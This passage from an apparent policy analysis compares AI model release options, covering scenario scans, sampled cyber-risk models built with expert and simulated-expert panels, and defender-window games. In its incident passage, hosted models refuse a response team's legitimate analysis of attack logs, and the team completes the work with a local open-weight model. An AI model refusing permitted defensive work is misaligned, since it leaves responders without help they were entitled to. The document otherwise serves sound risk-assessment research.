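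Commey also considers a state that already has its own system. Restricting the laboratory's model takes nothing away from that state but may still deprive domestic defenders. Open release with safeguards is then better if

extra benefit + harm that defenders prevent − extra misuse > ρ × extra one-off loss,

with everything on the left counted per year. At baseline values the right side is 0.133, the extra benefit is 0.26 and the extra misuse 0.21, so defenders would have to prevent harm of at least 0.08 a year. That is a low bar, but it applies only to harm from an adversary that already has the capability. A laboratory facing many kinds of attacker can't use this case for all of them.

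### Whether defenders deploy in time

A defender-first window gives protection only if the chosen defenders install something before the adversaries catch up. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance that they deploy before both the adversaries' success and the end of the window is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders win the race if it has no time limit. The second is the chance that someone has won by the time the window closes.

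Suppose that, on average, defenders need two years to deploy (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months to find a substitute (λ = 4). A one-year window then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. Extending it indefinitely would barely help, because the chance of success cannot exceed one in nine. An announced 12-month head start is therefore weak evidence that defenders will be protected.

The baseline is more favourable to the defenders, with an average deployment time of about five months (μ = 2.5). A six-month window gives them a 60 per cent chance, a one-year window 70 per cent, and a 1.72-year window 72 per cent, so almost all the head start comes in the first year. Commey proves that the best window shrinks to zero as adversaries get faster if the head start is the only benefit of waiting and every delay causes some loss.

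### The baseline result

The full comparison uses the curved harm function and finds that the best window length between zero and two years is 1.72 years. The table gives each policy's welfare and its components, calculated from Commey's formulas with the baseline values. Benefits raise welfare, and the other components lower it.

| Policy | Benefits | Harm from sophisticated adversaries | Opportunistic misuse | One-off loss | Cost of delay | Welfare |
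|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | 0.752 | 1.038 | 0.401 | 0.208 | 0.172 | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.971 | 1.030 | 0.673 | 0.380 | 0 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.229 | 1.617 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.143 | 0.807 | 1.771 | 0.520 | 0 | −1.955 |

The units have no outside meaning, so only the differences between policies matter. The window leads by only 0.045, and the defenders' head start doesn't explain this lead, since harm from sophisticated adversaries is slightly higher with the window than with immediate release. Instead, the gain from postponing opportunistic misuse and the permanent loss slightly exceeds the benefits lost by waiting plus the penalty for delay. This also explains why the best window is much longer than needed to give defenders their head start. Commey warns against reading the 1.72-year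 window as a recommendation, since it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

Safeguarded open weights score 0.347 higher than controlled access, but only because their benefits are assumed to be 0.743 higher. If that benefit advantage were about half as large, the two policies would tie. At these values, anyone who accepts the model's assumptions about attackers but thinks a hosted service brings nearly the same benefits as open weights would favor controlled access.

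Minimally restricted weights rank last because of opportunistic misuse. Sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards in both open policies, but the default safeguards still improve welfare by 0.843 in total. They deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13 per cent. If the defaults deterred very little, or hindered legitimate work much more, the result would reverse.

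### The scan of 2,048 cases

Results from a single baseline with invented values would be inconclusive, so Commey varies thirteen inputs together. They include the defenders' substitution rate, the ratio of the adversaries' rate to the defenders', the amount of opportunistic misuse, the deployment speed of selected defenders, the strength and inconvenience of safeguards, and the size of the permanent losses. Another scales the benefits of release, and one covers what could go wrong under controlled access, such as a breach at the provider.

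The scan uses a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points spread evenly through a space with many dimensions. Each of the 2,048 points sets values for all thirteen inputs. At each point, the code computes the best window and the welfare under each of the four policies, then records the policy with the highest welfare. The scan involves no randomness, so anyone who runs the code gets the same answer.

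Safeguarded open weights win at 43.6 per cent of the points, the defender-first window at 31.3 per cent, controlled access at 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights at 6.8 per cent. The winner usually has a clear lead, with a median margin of 0.227, but 118 of the defender-first window's 642 wins are by less than 0.01.

Commey also divides the range of each input into four equal parts and counts the wins in each part. The shares for controlled access are a good guide to which inputs matter most:

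| Input | Controlled access wins, lowest quarter of range | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible one-off loss under controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Adversaries' substitution speed | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Extra loss from minimally restricted release | 19.1% | 17.7% |

The amount of opportunistic misuse affects the share of points that controlled access wins almost three times as much as the adversaries' speed does, although the paper's title is about whom withholding delays. Benefits affect that share about twice as much as speed does. For safeguarded open weights, the important input is how much extra protection comes from having many defenders. This policy wins 26.8 per cent of the points in the lowest quarter of that input's range and 60.4 per cent in the highest.

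A map that varies only the adversaries' relative speed and the amount of opportunistic misuse shows which policy does best at each combination. Minimally restricted weights do best when there is very little misuse, because safeguards then have almost nothing to deter. Safeguarded open weights do best at moderate levels of misuse, and the window does best at higher ones. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Fast adversaries alone are therefore not enough reason to publish weights.

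### Why a share of cases is not a probability

Commey says that the shares describe the design of the scan and are not probabilities, so the 44 per cent share for safeguarded open weights is not a 44 per cent chance that this policy is best. The same warning applies to the count of failed cases in Robust Decision Making.

Each point counts equally, however likely it is, because the points are evenly spaced. Which points are evenly spaced also depends on how the analyst expresses an input. In the scan, the defenders' rate δ runs from 0.35 to 1.20 per year, so half of the points lie above 0.775, which is an average wait of less than 15.5 months. If the analyst instead expressed the same range as an average wait of 10 to 34 months and spaced the points evenly over that, only about 23 per cent would fall below 15.5 months. Both designs cover the same possibilities but would produce different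 shares.

The shares also depend on how wide the input ranges are. Commey repeats the scan with narrower and wider ranges for every input, all of which include the baseline. Controlled access wins 7.7 per cent of cases in the narrow design and 32.3 per cent in the wide one, while minimally restricted weights rise from 0.5 to 10.6 per cent. Safeguarded open weights win most often in all three designs, but their share in the wide one is 33.4 per cent, almost level with controlled access.

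The jump for controlled access comes from cases that only the wider limits allow. For instance, opportunistic misuse can reach 1.8 instead of 1.1, and the benefits of release can fall to zero. The middle design usually covers 55 to 75 per cent of the wide range for each input, but across thirteen inputs these fractions multiply to about 0.4 per cent. Only about eight of the 2,048 points in the wide design would fall inside the middle one, so the two scans examine almost entirely different cases.

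To turn a share into a probability, an analyst would have to say how likely each region of the space is, which requires the probability distributions that the scan was meant to avoid. Without them, supporters of open weights can cite the middle design and supporters of control can cite the wide one, but neither result shows anything about a real release. Adding many near-copies of one scenario would also shift the shares.

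The scan does show that no policy can be dismissed from the model's structure alone, because each one comes out best somewhere in all three designs. It also shows that the case for control needs a lot of opportunistic misuse, small benefits from release, and adversaries who struggle to find substitutes. If a laboratory favours control but its own evidence contradicts all three conditions, its case is weak within this model.

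### What the scan leaves fixed

The scan never varies the discount rate, the curvature of the harm function or the number of defenders that each policy reaches. Lowering the discount rate from 0.35 to 0.10, with everything else at baseline, widens the lead of safeguarded open weights over controlled access from 0.35 to 1.72, because benefits and yearly harm build up over a longer effective future while the permanent loss is still counted only once. That looks odd for weights that stay public for decades. If the yearly risk from the copies grew over time, a lower discount rate could have the opposite effect.

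Commey identifies the order of the benefits as the most influential assumption. In the model, minimally restricted weights always bring the largest benefits, followed by safeguarded weights, the window and controlled access. The scan can change the size of the differences but not the order. A company that sells API access to the public would probably dispute that its service is the least beneficial option. No point in the scan represents the view that a reliable hosted service helps more people than weights they can't run.

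The scan also keeps the assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, so no rival's release can equip both at once. This assumption accounts for most of the lead of safeguarded open weights over controlled access. Controlled access looks bad in the baseline partly because adversaries sometimes have a substitute when defenders don't. These periods take up 16 per cent of discounted time but produce 35 per cent of the harm from sophisticated adversaries. If both sides got a substitute at the same time, at the adversaries' baseline rate, these periods would disappear and the lead would fall from 0.35 to about 0.10.

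Publishing weights doesn't equip everyone at once either. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, came out in July 2026, and its developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A state agency can probably get those chips sooner than a village water company can. Commey tests delays of up to nine months between release and use. In those tests, immediate safeguarded release beats the window only when defenders start using the weights before sophisticated adversaries do.

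The results also depend on which policies the model compares. Three of the four end in open weights, since even the defender-first window must end with a public release within two years. A laboratory might prefer to give defenders early access and then sell a monitored API indefinitely, but the model doesn't include that option.

### Six unmeasured quantities

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured:

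- how long sophisticated adversaries take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route
- how long it takes, and what it costs, for different kinds of defenders to get one they may legally use
- how long defenders need to turn access into tested, installed protection
- how many attackers only an easy public release would equip, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defence comes from wide participation, and how the cost of turning the system into protection compares with the cost of turning it into attacks
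- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay on the defender's own machines

The best public evidence on substitutes comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

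A lag of four to seven months would mean a rate of between 1.7 and 3 a year, well above the baseline's 0.95, if every adversary got a substitute exactly when an open model caught up. But some adversaries could steal a model sooner, and others couldn't run an open one when it arrived. An open model also reaches defenders, which raises δ along with λ. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence and says its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026 for the newer GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

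The lag also depends on what counts as an adequate substitute. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still rated it significantly below the best closed American models. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, reported by The Decoder, put it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American systems. A criminal who needs only the abilities of last winter's best model may already have a substitute, while one who needs this month's does not. The scenario model can't represent this difference because it records only whether a substitute exists.

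Cost affects who can use a substitute. At advertised prices, one long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models that AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. These figures cover only model use, not the attackers' labour or anything else an attack requires.

There is less evidence about defence. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects software flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to fix them. Commey notes that the White House reported in the announcement that work had begun, but gave no figures for how quickly the flaws were repaired. Those figures would help to estimate μ.

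One incident that month illustrates the sixth quantity. AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models through their APIs, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This one case doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how much time responders lose to them. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run in-house for work that hosted models refuse. Commey suggests that critical-infrastructure operators could hold such a model without anyone publishing its weights. None of the four policies represents this arrangement.

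## Building a sampled risk model

Analysts building a sampled risk model have to judge how likely the different values of each uncertain input are, a step Commey's scan did not include. If the resulting input distributions are sound, the share of draws in which an outcome occurs is an estimate of its probability. Most of the work therefore goes into choosing the distributions.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide this work into six steps:

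1. Choose the pathways to harm that are worth modelling.
2. Split each pathway into stages that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk when attackers have no useful AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of an AI model's ability, such as test scores.
5. Estimate how each stage changes as the scores rise.
6. Sample all the estimates together and report the distribution of harm.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and that nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a chain of events would damage a reactor's core. The paper keeps the method's structure, but assessors choose broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of giving exact probabilities.

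### From pathways to stages

Murray and colleagues describe each pathway from an attacker to a harm by its attacker, target and method of attack. In cybersecurity, their categories produced 560 combinations, far too many to model. They kept those that have happened before, are plausible and would probably benefit from AI. Their companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), ended up with nine, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state.

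This selection favours familiar attacks. The team thinks that is acceptable over the next twelve months, when new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk. It is less acceptable for open weights, which people can go on using for years. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to search more widely, by asking what harm a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the actions open to it could each cause. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

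Engineers use two standard diagrams to split a pathway into stages. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome, such as a company losing its files, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a triggering event, such as criminals finding an unpatched server, and branches forward according to whether each later step succeeds or fails.

Both diagrams become awkward when several steps share a cause. For example, a skilled attacker is more likely to succeed at every step. A Bayesian network handles this by giving each uncertain quantity a node and drawing arrows from causes to effects. Each node's probability depends on the nodes pointing to it, so a single "attacker's skill" node can influence several steps. Murray and colleagues place small trees inside such a network.

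How probabilities combine at each junction depends on what the attacker needs. If every step is necessary, the probabilities multiply. If either of two independent routes is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the chances of success by each route. With a 30 per cent chance by phishing and a 40 per cent chance through an unpatched server, that gives 58 per cent. An attacker who can try only one route has at most a 40 per cent chance.

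Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of the AI model. But two experts may imagine different methods for the same step, so their combined estimates may describe an attack that nobody would carry out. Small steps also leave out routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for. Analysts can add a "leak" term, a small probability that the attack succeeds by some unlisted route. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, so their models have no equivalent of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

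A deeper difficulty, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, is that nobody can divide a neural network into parts and estimate its reliability from their failure rates, as an engineer can with the generators, lines and transformers of a power grid. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee. This matters most for harm that an AI system causes by itself, because in a model of misuse the tree describes an attack on a company, and security specialists know the steps of such attacks fairly well.

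### A calculation with three stages

In this invented example, criminals launch 1,000 attacks a year on a group of companies. To succeed, an attacker must get into a company's network, gain an administrator's control and lock the company's files. Analysts don't know how often each stage succeeds, so they give a range for each and treat every value within it as equally likely.

| Stage | Lowest chance of success | Highest | Average |
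|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Gain administrator control | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Lock the files | 50% | 90% | 70% |

The computer draws one value from each range, say 22, 71 and 58 per cent, and multiplies them to get 9.1 per cent, or 91 successful attacks. It repeats this thousands of times. The average settles at 126 successful attacks, because 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126. Five per cent of the draws exceed 237. If all three stages were at the top of their ranges, there would be 360 successful attacks, but hardly any draws come close to that.

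If AI helps criminals find ways into networks and raises the range for the first stage to between 20 and 70 per cent, the average rises to 189 and the 95th percentile to 338.

So far the calculation has drawn the values for the three stages independently. But the analysts may be unsure about all of them for the same reason, for instance because they don't know how careful the companies are. If the companies are careless, all three stages are easy. The last row of the next table shows the extreme case, in which all three values rise and fall together.

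| Assumptions | Average successful attacks | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, stages independent | 126 | 237 |
| AI helps with the first stage, stages independent | 189 | 338 |
| No AI, stages rise and fall together | 147 | 329 |

Linking the stages raises the 95th percentile almost as much as the AI does, and it can also change which release option ranks first. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to neglect such links.

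Murray and colleagues deal with dependence in three ways. They ask experts for the probability of each stage given that the attacker has completed the one before. They tie the estimates to the same test scores, which accounts for some of what the stages have in common. And in each draw the computer picks one expert at random and uses only that person's estimates, so one expert's view that companies are careless affects every stage. The models leave out other links, such as the way a higher success rate would probably attract more criminals.

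The 95th percentile of 237 means that the analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that the yearly average number of successful attacks is above 237. It doesn't mean that one year in twenty will have more than 237. Murray and colleagues' models likewise sample only epistemic uncertainty. The two readings differ little when there are hundreds of attacks a year, because chance variation is then small. They differ greatly for a disaster expected once in fifty years, because most years have none.

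### Where the baseline comes from

The cyber study gives its calculations for one pathway, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. The gang steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. The researchers estimated four quantities, assuming the gang has no useful AI.

To estimate the number of gangs, the team started with about 700 "affiliates", groups that rent their ransomware from larger operators. This assumes 150 affiliates for each of the three biggest operators and 50 for each of five others. About 200 of the affiliates would be ten-person gangs, 80 of those gangs would attack companies of the right size, and 32 of the 80 would both steal and encrypt data. Since 29 per cent of ransomware attackers get in by exploiting a software flaw, that leaves roughly 10 gangs. More cautious and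 more generous assumptions gave a range of 1 to 40.

Gangs don't publish their failures, so the number of attempts is harder to estimate. The team estimated 150 attempts a year per gang from the labour an attack requires, 350 from the number of known successes, and 400 from the income a gang would need to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The chance that an attempt succeeds is 6.4 per cent, the product of the estimates for each stage. These include 50 per cent for getting malicious code to run, 70 per cent for gaining higher privileges and 65 per cent for spreading through the network. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since roughly 30 per cent of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000.

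Multiplying these best guesses gives 128 successful attacks and about $104 million of damage a year. That is too low for an average, because an expert's "best guess" is usually the most likely value, and in a lopsided range the average lies further towards the long end. The team therefore fits a curve to each range. For quantities with no natural upper limit they use the PERT distribution, whose average is

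(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Treating 1 and 40 as the ends of the range makes the average number of gangs 13.5 instead of 10. Doing the same for attempts and costs raises the yearly damage to about $182 million, even though the best guesses stay the same.

Murray and colleagues measure the risk that AI adds to a world without it, which includes the risk from what criminals can already do with existing models. A release decision needs a baseline that includes those models, so an analyst would have to run the risk model once with the best available substitute and once with the new system, and compare the results.

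### Estimating what AI adds

No records show how much a given AI model raises a gang's success rate, so the team used benchmarks as indirect evidence. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that developers can run cheaply on any model. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, as would expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, but both are expensive, and their results soon go out of date because they apply to one model. The team thinks there are still too few reports of real incidents involving AI.

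The cyber study uses two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. It has no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers had a language model produce one and asked a security specialist to check part of it.

The team then picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each stage of the attack, they asked experts to estimate the gang's chance of success if it had unrestricted use of an AI model that could reliably solve a particular task but no harder one. The answers link each test score to a level of risk, so analysts can estimate the risk from a new model from its scores, without another panel.

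The link is weak where the tasks have little to do with the attack. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), although the amateur phishing pathway depends on it. The team acknowledges this gap but assumes that puzzle scores still give some indication of how much the AI would help.

#### The expert panel

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make estimates for one pathway, ransomware against smaller companies, and nine agreed. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first worked alone and gave four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. The experts explained their reasoning in writing, then met online to discuss their disagreements. Superforecasters (people with a strong record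 of predicting events) led the discussion. Each expert then made a second set of estimates alone.

Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence, and the discussion lets people correct misunderstandings. But the process is slow. The pathway has ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates in each round. Murray and colleagues say that one pathway can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. To reduce the work, they don't ask about stages that attackers already complete at least 85 per cent of the time.

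#### Simulated experts

For the other eight pathways, the team put the questions to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of people. The model answered in five roles, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The team compared both panels on the ransomware pathway. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

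The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than people did, which may only mean that one language model playing five roles doesn't give five independent opinions. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though the instructions said that a model able to solve the harder task could also solve the easier ones.

#### Other ways to get the numbers

Murray and colleagues describe two alternatives. Researchers led by Mikel Rodriguez started from a large collection of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, had experts identify the steps that take up at least 10 per cent of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. Luca Righetti worked from hypothetical experiments about biological weapons. He asked, for example, how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI increased by 10 percentage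 points the share of science students who can make a virus as complex as influenza. Experimenters can measure that share, or something close to it, but they can't test how many more attacks would result from an increase in it, so that estimate still depends on judgement.

### What the cyber study found

The team ran every pathway at two levels of ability. One was the best performance it knew of in October 2025, when the top models solved 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The other was the ability of an AI that solves the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

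At the 2025 level, seven of the nine pathways had more expected damage than with no AI. The biggest proportional increase was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts thought that AI already helped to write personal emails and research victims. An AI that solved both benchmarks raised expected damage substantially further. In some pathways, the increase came mostly from more attackers, and in others from attacks that were more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected that more attempts would attract the police.

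The team also looked for signs that AI would let criminals move on to larger targets. It found little evidence of this for ransomware, where AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones.

Expected damage fell in two pathways at the 2025 level, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. The team also identified a second cause, which was that the language model replaced baseline ranges that were often wide and lopsided with narrow, symmetrical ones. For example, the baseline number of gangs might run from 1 to 40, with 10 most likely, and the estimate with AI from 8 to 14, with 11 most likely. The most likely number rises, but the average under the PERT formula falls from 13.5 to 11. An analyst who saw only the averages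 would conclude that AI had reduced the number of gangs by 19 per cent.

This fault could affect a release decision. If one group estimates the harm from open weights and another estimates the harm from an API, the two estimates may differ only because one group gave wider ranges.

The models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI, so they can't compare release options. The team suggests adding the probability that an attacker gets around the safeguards, which could differ between release options. In the three-stage example, successful attacks rise from 126 to 189 if every criminal has the AI, but only to about 139 if safeguards block four out of five of them.

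The models also leave out what defenders could do with AI, because the team thinks attackers will probably adopt it faster. But unlike Commey's model, one that counts only the help AI gives attackers can never favour a wider release.

### The case against the numbers

Critics of such models can point out that the probabilities have no firm basis. Murray and colleagues concede that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score with an attacker's success. Their nine experts were those who accepted an invitation. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. Sampling such estimates 10,000 times makes the average more precise without making the estimates more accurate.

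An answer such as 6.4 per cent also looks more exact than it is. The team put the chance of getting malicious code to run at 50 per cent, with a range from 20 to 90. Varying only that estimate across its range gives overall success rates from 2.6 to 11.5 per cent. The full model's output includes this uncertainty, but a manager reading a summary may remember only the central number.

To avoid false precision, Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues describe the approach as multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm, then placing the result on a ten-level grid of likelihood and severity. The UK government's National Risk Register also uses a grid to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

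Bands represent thin evidence more honestly, but they are often too coarse for choosing between release options. Suppose the three chances lie between 10 and 100 per cent, between 1 and 10 per cent, and between 1 and 10 per cent. Their product could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The AI in the three-stage example raises successful attacks by half, and tenfold bands would usually hide an increase of that size.

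Experts also find it hard to imagine how much a rare disaster adds to an average, so their ranges probably leave out some of that contribution. The team suspects that this makes its totals too low wherever a few enormous losses account for much of the damage. A model can't represent new kinds of attack as a multiple of the baseline, because their baseline is zero.

### Checking the estimates

The main reply is that people can discover when an explicit estimate is wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of "significantly" more cybercrime is hard to refute. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, something in the model needs correcting.

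Outsiders can also check the working. For example, the cyber study's figure of 350 attempts a year is based on a success rate of about 10 per cent, but the study later gives a rate of 6.4 per cent. With the lower rate, the same reasoning gives about 550 attempts, which is above the top of the team's range. A critic can correct this and rerun the model, but could not do so if the team had written only that gangs attack "frequently".

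The estimates are open to correction, but there is little evidence so far that they are accurate. The usual test is calibration, which compares stated confidence with results. If an expert is well calibrated, about 20 per cent of the events they give a 20 per cent chance will happen. None of the panel's estimates has been tested this way, because they concern AI models at fixed levels of ability and quantities that nobody records.

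The team measured whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they perhaps should if they know their peers disagree with them. The correlation averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so only some experts seem to adjust their confidence sensibly. The team notes that the whole group could still be far from the truth.

To test the reviewers of the baseline, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers can catch large errors in a field with plenty of past cases, but the experiment involved only one person and did not test whether he could supply correct probabilities himself.

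A better test would be to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks, then compare them with the results, as Murray and colleagues want to do. Security companies could also check whether predicted changes appear in real attacks. For example, the ransomware model predicts that attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI models solve BountyBench. But AI models, attackers' habits and defences all change at the same time, so a rise in attacks might have another cause.

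This kind of checking works much better for ransomware than for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. Ten years without such an epidemic would favour the second forecaster only slightly, because the first estimate implies a 90 per cent chance of that outcome and the second implies 99 per cent.

Analysts can still test parts of such a forecast. An experiment lasting a few months could show whether novices with an AI model complete a laboratory procedure more often than novices without one, and researchers can score the predictions made beforehand. Analysts would still have to use judgement to estimate how many people would want to cause an epidemic. An error in that estimate matters for ranking release options by harm only if some options would tempt more people than others, as open weights might.

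## Two probability models of release timing and access

Two papers from July 2026 compare release options, which Murray and colleagues' cyber models can't do. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, work out how long a laboratory should let defenders use a new model before attackers get it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate how much cybercrime a model would add each year under each form of access. Both papers use probabilities, but only Landolt and colleagues draw any of their inputs from distributions.

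### The race to patch a flaw

The software industry already gives defenders a head start. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and waits about 90 days before publishing it, which works if attackers don't find the same flaw in the meantime. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI models weaken this arrangement because attackers can now find flaws independently and cheaply. They therefore study a different head start, in which defenders get the better AI model first.

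Their model is a game with three players. The laboratory moves first and commits to one of three policies:

- **Public release.** Attackers and defenders get the new model at the same time.
- **Defender-only window.** Defenders get it immediately, and attackers get it a chosen number of weeks later.
- **Embargo.** Nobody gets it, and both sides keep using the previous model.

One attacker and one defender then compete for 48 weekly rounds over one, two or three software flaws. Each can take one action a week. The attacker must detect a flaw and then build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The defender must detect the flaw, build a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping always works, but every other action succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI model the player has. A player who fails can try again the next week. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also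 compare the patched software with the old version, see what changed and build an exploit from that.

An attacker with a working exploit does 1 unit of damage a week, multiplied by the share of systems that still lack the patch. After the patch ships, that share falls by about 11 percentage points a week, so the rollout takes nine weeks, and no AI model speeds it up. If the attacker already has an exploit when the patch ships, they do about 5 units of damage during the rollout, as much as in five weeks with no patch.

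The nine weeks come from an industry figure that software companies take an average of 63 days to fix a flaw. Landolt and colleagues use this average as the time by which every system has the patch, so their modeled rollout is probably too fast.

The laboratory's payoff is

U = −(expected damage) − 0.05 × (defender's actions) − 0.05 × (weeks of delay).

The delay is zero for a public release, the length of the window for a defender-only release, and 48 weeks for an embargo. Landolt and colleagues find each side's best strategy by working backward from the last week. They repeat this for every policy and window length, then pick the option with the highest payoff.

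Their main case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the US developer Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The next table gives average times calculated from the success rates they use. These averages are for one flaw that both sides work on every week, with a window that lasts longer than the race.

| Policy | Weeks until attackers have an exploit | Weeks until defenders ship a patch |
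|---|---|---|
| Public release of Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender-only window | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Embargo (both sides keep Opus 4.6) | 11.7 | 13.2 |

Defenders finish first on average only with the window. In the full game with two flaws, the defender's welfare is −13.22 if Mythos Preview is released publicly, and the attacker attacks in 34 per cent of weeks. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, welfare rises to −9.47 and the attack rate falls to 26 per cent.

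Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having better tools than attackers but gain almost nothing when both sides' tools improve together. When both sides move from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, welfare hardly changes (−13.79 to −13.22) and the attack rate rises from 27 to 34 per cent. They attribute this to the defender's longer list of tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because at GPT-4o's rates the defender ships a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker needs 39. The attacker finishes first on average only from Claude Opus 4.5 onward. The 48-week limit also makes the older models look safer, because the game ignores later damage.

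Much of the window's success follows from the game's rules. Higher success rates can't hurt a player, who could always choose to act less often. So if the new model is at least as good as the old one at every task, a longer window never increases the expected damage, and the harm from delay is the main reason to end it. An embargo is even less likely to be the best option, because it causes as much delay as a 48-week window and leaves the defender with a worse model.

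### Where the success rates come from

Nobody has measured how often a security team with a given AI model builds a patch in a given week. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts: a defensive specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The personas read benchmark results for attack and defence, data on how quickly attackers exploit published flaws, and the developers' reports on each AI model, then estimated five weekly success rates for each of five AI models. For building an exploit, the panel's average estimate was 14 per cent with Opus 4.6 and 26 per cent with Mythos Preview. For building a patch, it was 24 and 31 per cent. The newer model therefore raises the estimated success rate more for attackers than for defenders, which is why a window looks attractive for this release.

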